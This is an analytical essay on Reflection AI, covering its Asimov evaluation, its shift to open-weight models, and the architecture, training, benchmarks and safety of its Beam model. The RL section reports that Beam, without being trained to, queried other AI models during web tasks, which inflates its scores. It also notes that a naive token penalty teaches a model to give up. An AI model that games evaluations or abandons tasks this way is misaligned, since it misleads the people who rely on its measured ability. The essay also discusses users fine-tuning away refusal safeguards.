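Reflection AI asked maintainers of large open-source projects to compare answers to complex questions without knowing which tool had written each one. The company reports that they preferred Asimov's answers 60–80% of the time over those from Cursor Ask and Anthropic's Claude Code, running the models Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

After Laskin's interview with Wired, The Decoder and SiliconANGLE reported that developers preferred Asimov 82% of the time and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 63% of the time. These can't be results from one head-to-head comparison, because they add up to 145%. Perhaps the developers rated each tool's answers separately. A simpler possibility is that both numbers are Asimov's win rates against two different rivals, which would roughly match the 60–80% range. In that case, Claude Code might have won 37% of its comparisons.

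The published accounts do not include the number of maintainers or questions. With 50 questions, a win rate of 63% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, just enough to include a tie.

The test probably also didn't measure the benefit of Asimov's main selling point, reading a company's private messages and storing its team's knowledge, because open-source projects hold most of their discussions in public. SiliconANGLE points out that the survey left out OpenAI's models, GitHub Copilot and Devin, another coding agent. Reflection wanted real-world evaluations to replace benchmarks, but the survey was weak evidence.

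### Why start with understanding?

SiliconANGLE reported in March that Reflection planned to build agents that would find security flaws, reduce memory use and test code. Laskin had compared existing assistants to cruise control and promised something more like a self-driving car. Asimov explained code but left engineers to make the changes themselves.

Reflection AI gives two reasons for starting with a tool that explains code. It says engineers in large codebases spend up to 70% of their time understanding and designing code and only about 10% writing it, so such a tool could save more time. The company also believed that "superintelligent code understanding is the prerequisite for superintelligent code generation". For example, an agent that doesn't know why a payment system retries three times may remove the retries, thinking they are a mistake, and the tests may still pass. Laskin told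 Wired that the field was in a "semi-autonomous phase", with agents only starting to work. A tool that answers questions is also a safer first product, since an engineer can ignore a wrong answer before it damages anything.

Good coding agents plausibly need this knowledge, but it is less plausible that understanding has to come first as a separate product. An agent can look up what it needs while it writes the code, and the progress of 2026 came largely from agents that do both.

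### What happened to coding by late 2026

Laskin's expectation that agents would gain depth in coding has held up well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research, METR found that horizons on its tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Reflection launched. A January 2026 interview with METR researcher David Rein on the AXRP podcast (episode 47) cites the example of Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

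Laskin's standard for reliability was higher than a 50% success rate, though. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Real failures don't come at a constant rate, but the calculation shows how much a stricter standard can shorten the tasks a model can handle.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's securities filing, which are based on daily work rather than tests. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Volume is a poor measure of useful software, and Anthropic sells the product it is describing, but it would be hard to attribute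 a change this large to those problems alone.

These results support Laskin's bet on coding but count against the claim about side quests. Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers made most of the progress while also building general-purpose models, so depth in coding did not require a company that worked on nothing else.

### What happened to everything else

The evidence for the second step is much weaker. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people readily take METR's results as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the tasks are in software engineering. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended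 tasks. Both can be right if AI is improving at open-ended tasks, but more slowly than at verifiable ones.

You would expect such a gap if Laskin was right on Manifold and the essay was wrong. RL makes a model much better at work where a program can check the result, and less of the gain reaches work that nobody can check well. Anthropic's own research suggests something similar. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That was a very fast rise from under 1% in February, but still far below the share of code that Claude writes. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference is only suggestive.

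None of these figures isolates the effect of training on coding. The large labs train their models on many kinds of task, so a model that improves at both code and legal analysis may have been trained on both. A cleaner test would be to start with two copies of one model, train only one of them with RL on coding, and compare them on other work.

Reflection moved on before finishing the first step. The page for *RL for Autonomous Coding*, a talk by Reflection researcher Chowdhery, describes the company as expanding in 2025 from autonomous coding toward general agentic reasoning. By October 2025, Laskin was arguing for American open-weight models.

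## October 2025 to December 2026: the case for American open models, and Beam

In October 2025 Reflection announced that it had raised $2 billion and had a new aim of building open-weight models as capable as the best in the world. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Turing Post points out that Lightspeed, an investor, did not mention openness when it described the company in March 2025. Lightspeed wrote instead about reaching superintelligence through autonomous coding. By October Reflection was promising "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". Its research page still gives superintelligence as the goal, but adds that staying open will keep the power of superintelligence from being "captured by a few".

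### Why open, and why American?

Laskin argues both for open models over closed ones and for American models over Chinese ones. The two arguments need separate support, because the Chinese models that worried him were already open.

Laskin called those models a "wake-up call" in October 2025, and has also spoken of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. According to eWeek, DeepSeek had claimed that training its R1 model cost less than $6 million, while American labs were spending billions. In April 2026 Laskin told CNBC that the best open models were coming from China.

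That was right, and remained so at the end of the year. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, looked at the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. The most used open models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent. Nvidia's Nemotron was the highest-ranked American open model, and the next, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was 19th. The Sputnik comparison fits less well, because in 1957 the Soviet Union had done something the United States had not, whereas in 2026 the strongest models overall were still American, though closed. The gap narrowed in July, when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it appeared that Kimi K3 might rival the best American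 systems at a fraction of the cost.

In an interview on 10 October 2025, summarised by TBPN Digest, Laskin described Reflection's plan as an "American DeepSeek". He argued that many companies could not use DeepSeek's own models because of legal exposure, compliance rules and doubts about where the training data came from. A bank whose lawyers forbid Chinese models, for example, has to pay for a closed American model or use a weaker open one, while a foreign competitor runs the best open model for the price of the hardware. A year later, Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, similarly described Beam's likely users as Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models.

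It is hard to tell how many such buyers there are. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that many American companies were already adopting Chinese open models because they cost less. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers sends no data to China, so the remaining worry is how the developer trained the model.

Laskin's position on data provenance is awkward. Particle News reports that he stressed provenance to win the trust of companies and governments, but also that Reflection planned to keep its datasets and full training pipelines private and make money by selling AI systems to those same customers. Published weights don't settle the question of provenance for Beam or for DeepSeek, so a buyer who asks what went into Reflection's model has to take the company's word for it. That may well satisfy a legal department,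 because Reflection is an American supplier that a customer can question and, if necessary, sue.

Laskin's argument for openness is about control. When Reflection unveiled Beam in October 2026, he said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). This is close to true for a customer that can't train its own model, though not by definition, since Google owns Gemini and keeps it closed. A hospital that downloads the weights can keep using the same model even if the developer raises its prices, withdraws the model or goes bankrupt. With a closed model, the hospital depends on the developer for continued access and pays whatever price the developer sets. But this argument applies equally to Kimi K3. It supports American models in particular only if some buyers can't use Chinese ones,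 and the company's pitch of "open frontier models the West can own", as Kosner puts it, depends on both the argument about control and that further claim.

### How Beam works

Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In October 2025 it had planned a first release for 2026, according to Particle News. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median forecast of 25 January 2027 for the release, partly because Reflection had been saying "later this year" for a long time.

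Reflection AI released Beam's weights with code templates for fine-tuning, smaller compressed versions, and a lightweight "drafter" model that speeds up Beam by writing a first version of its output for Beam to check. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, also lists tools for measuring how a customer's changes affect the model. These materials are not enough to retrain Beam from scratch.

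Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for any one token (a word or part of a word). It has 52 layers. In a typical model of this kind, an expert layer handles each token as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers.
2. A small network, the router, scores the layer's experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, on how useful they are likely to be for this token.
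3. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores.
4. The result goes to the next layer, which may choose quite different experts.

Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, or about 46 billion operations for Beam, compared with about a trillion if it used all its parameters every time. All the experts have to be loaded into memory because the router may select any of them, and at one byte per parameter they take up about 500 gigabytes. Running Beam therefore takes a server with several expensive chips, although anyone may own a copy.

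### The reinforcement learning run

With Beam, Reflection acted on Laskin's old conviction that RL could go much further than anyone had taken it. The company first trained the model to predict text, using 23.8 trillion tokens and 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks. The RL run then used 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. RL therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as the text-prediction training, averaging about four minutes on one chip per rollout.

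Most of these rollouts need somewhere to run, such as a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model can edit files and run tests without breaking anything. Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for experiments and evaluations, according to Marshall. The company believes this was one of the largest RL runs by any developer of open models.

The training also penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a team that does this "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". A simple version of such a reward shows why:

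reward = success − λ × (thousands of tokens used)

Here success is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let λ be 0.01, and suppose a serious attempt takes 30,000 tokens, which makes the penalty 0.3. A model that solves the task 20% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, less than the zero it would get by giving up immediately. If it solves the task 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.5, or 0.7 if it needs only 10,000 tokens. The penalty becomes useful only once the model is good enough at the task. Antonoglou's solution was to do a very large amount of RL, after which the model learns to be both successful and brief.

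Antonoglou also said that "you don't give up anything" for the shorter answers. That seems too strong, because Beam has a reasoning-effort setting that lets users trade length against performance.

Reflection reports that Beam's performance kept rising as the run used more computation, which fits Laskin's claim in 2025 that RL had no known ceiling. More surprisingly, Beam got better at browsing the web although the training included no browsing tasks. This is some evidence against a strict version of Laskin's claim in March 2025 that RL ties a model to the environment it trains in, but the training did cover other kinds of tool use. The improvement also had limits. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Beam scored 77.4, about the same as the American model Inkling (77.1) and far below Kimi K3 (91.2).

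Beam also learned to query other AI models when it had web access, though no one had trained it to do so. A score is a poor measure of a model's own ability if the model can get the answer from a better one.

### How good is it?

The main claim for Beam is that it matches GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the inference compute, meaning the computation needed to produce the answers. Reflection's tables also cover coding and the use of tools. Park (2026), in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, copied them out, including the parts where Beam loses. Some of the scores are:

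| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 44.4 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal Bench v2.1 (command line) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 | 63.8 |
| AutomationBench (tool use) | 37.0 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 | – |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 78.7 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 82.3 | – | 76.0 |
| tau3 banking (tool use) | 38.0 | 37.1 | – | 37.1 | – | 25.0 |

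Beam is level with GLM-5.2 or slightly better. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the preview. Beam scores lower than GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on every test it shares with either, and it beats Kimi K3 on only one test, by less than a point.

The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the most damaging to Beam, since the two models are about the same size and meant for the same everyday work. Park counts nine tests with scores for both, and DeepSeek scores higher on seven. On the command-line tasks, Beam fails about twice as often (19.9% versus 9.4%).

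In the tables, Beam scored 34.6 on a test of answering questions about a codebase, against 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3. The other two models' scores are identical to their scores on DeepSWE, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row. If they are correct, Beam is weakest at the task that was the whole purpose of Reflection's earlier product, Asimov.

Reflection concedes that Kimi K3 is more capable and bases its case for Beam on efficiency. It estimates the computation for a task by multiplying a model's active parameters by the tokens it generates. This is a sensible rough measure, and the company describes its comparison with GLM-5.2 as approximate. Forlini reports the same factor of three to four as an advantage over Western open models, which is a different claim. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, said early signs suggested that Beam was among the most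 token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence.

However, Reflection leaves DeepSeek out of its chart of scores against tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash, but a buyer should care about the cost of each solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. With the DeepSWE scores above, a Beam attempt would have to cost about 60% as much as a DeepSeek attempt (44.4 / 74.2) to break even. Failed attempts also take up an engineer's time.

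Beam did better against other Western models. It beat Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on every coding and tool-use test where they had scores, and Reflection said it advanced the frontier for "the Western open ecosystem". Ten days after the preview, and one day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token, so each token takes about 1.8 times as much computation as one of Beam's. Meta hasn't published how many tokens Muse Spark Open needs per task, so it's unclear which model is more efficient. Beam's licence is clearly better for customers, because Meta requires products built on its model to display the model's name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they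 can sell access to it.

*Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reports that Antonoglou told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" that year. Beam is far from that by the company's own figures. It also did not close the gap that Laskin had warned about a year earlier. But it is a respectable first model from a company that had about 230 employees in July, and it gives buyers who rule out Chinese models a better choice than they had before the autumn.

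Laskin preferred tests on customers' real work to benchmarks like these. Open weights help with such tests, since any company can download Beam and try it on its own code.

### Are open weights safer?

Reflection claims in its mission statement that open systems are safer, because "when systems are open to inspection, more researchers can identify vulnerabilities" and improve the safeguards. The argument has some merit. With the weights, a researcher can run millions of tests without the developer's permission and study the model's internal activity as well as its answers. The developer also can't replace the model unannounced partway through the study.

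Reflection also compares open models to open-source software, but faults in a model are harder to find and fix. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read 501 billion parameters that way, and outsiders don't have the training data that might explain a fault. If researchers find that Beam helps with a dangerous request, Reflection can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

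The main objection is that users can remove the safeguards. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and more training can undo this. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts and add filters that users can't remove, but none of this is possible once a model runs on somebody else's computer. Reflection takes the problem somewhat seriously, since its release includes tools for measuring how customisation changes Beam's safety guardrails. These tools will help companies avoid weakening the safeguards by accident, but they won't stop users from weakening them deliberately.

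Laskin's 2024 definition of safety as reliability doesn't answer this objection either, since it leaves out misuse.

Reflection could fairly reply that Beam adds little danger while stronger Chinese models are free to download, because someone seeking help with a cyberattack would have little reason to choose Beam. This argument is convincing for Beam, but it gets weaker as Reflection nears its goal of releasing the world's most powerful open-weight model. If the company succeeded, no stronger open model would already be available.

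The timing matters most for abilities such as hacking. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Defenders can use such a lead to repair their systems before these abilities spread. An American developer that released weights at the frontier would remove the delay for everyone, including the countries Laskin wants to compete with. The US government has so far leaned towards openness, and in August the White House finalised an exemption from security review for open-weight models, according to FutureSearch.

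Other critics object to what open models would do to the industry. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". Laskin's company fears the opposite, that a few firms will control the technology. Neither company is neutral, since OpenAI makes its money from closed models and Reflection hopes to make money from open ones.

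### Who benefits

Nvidia put about $800 million into the October 2025 round, or 40% of the total. Reflection has since agreed to spend far more on computing power than it raised in that round, including $6.3 billion with SpaceX in June 2026 and $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius in July. The SpaceX deal gives Reflection access to Nvidia chips, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) points out that Nvidia is therefore funding a company that creates demand for its products. Nvidia would also gain if open models became popular, because every company that runs its own copy needs hardware. This helps to explain why investors found Laskin's arguments attractive, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. The October 2025 round valued Reflection at $8 billion. In April 2026, six months before the company released a model, Laskin told CNBC that it was raising money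 at a $25 billion valuation.

In May 2026 Reflection also agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War, which can't easily use Chinese ones. The agreements support Laskin's claim that there is demand from such buyers, and they give Reflection a commercial reason to describe open models as a national contest.

On 10 October 2026, five days after the preview of Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. According to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), which relayed the report, Nvidia might hire the staff and license the technology instead of buying the whole company, which could avoid a long review by regulators. An agreement was possible within weeks, but the talks could collapse. On 30 November, Mark's *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection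 AI deal* (2026) still described the talks as early-stage.

A sale would put Reflection's future models under the control of the world's dominant AI chipmaker, which is hard to reconcile with keeping intelligence from being "captured by a few". Beam would stay free because a new owner could not take back the copies already released under Apache 2.0.
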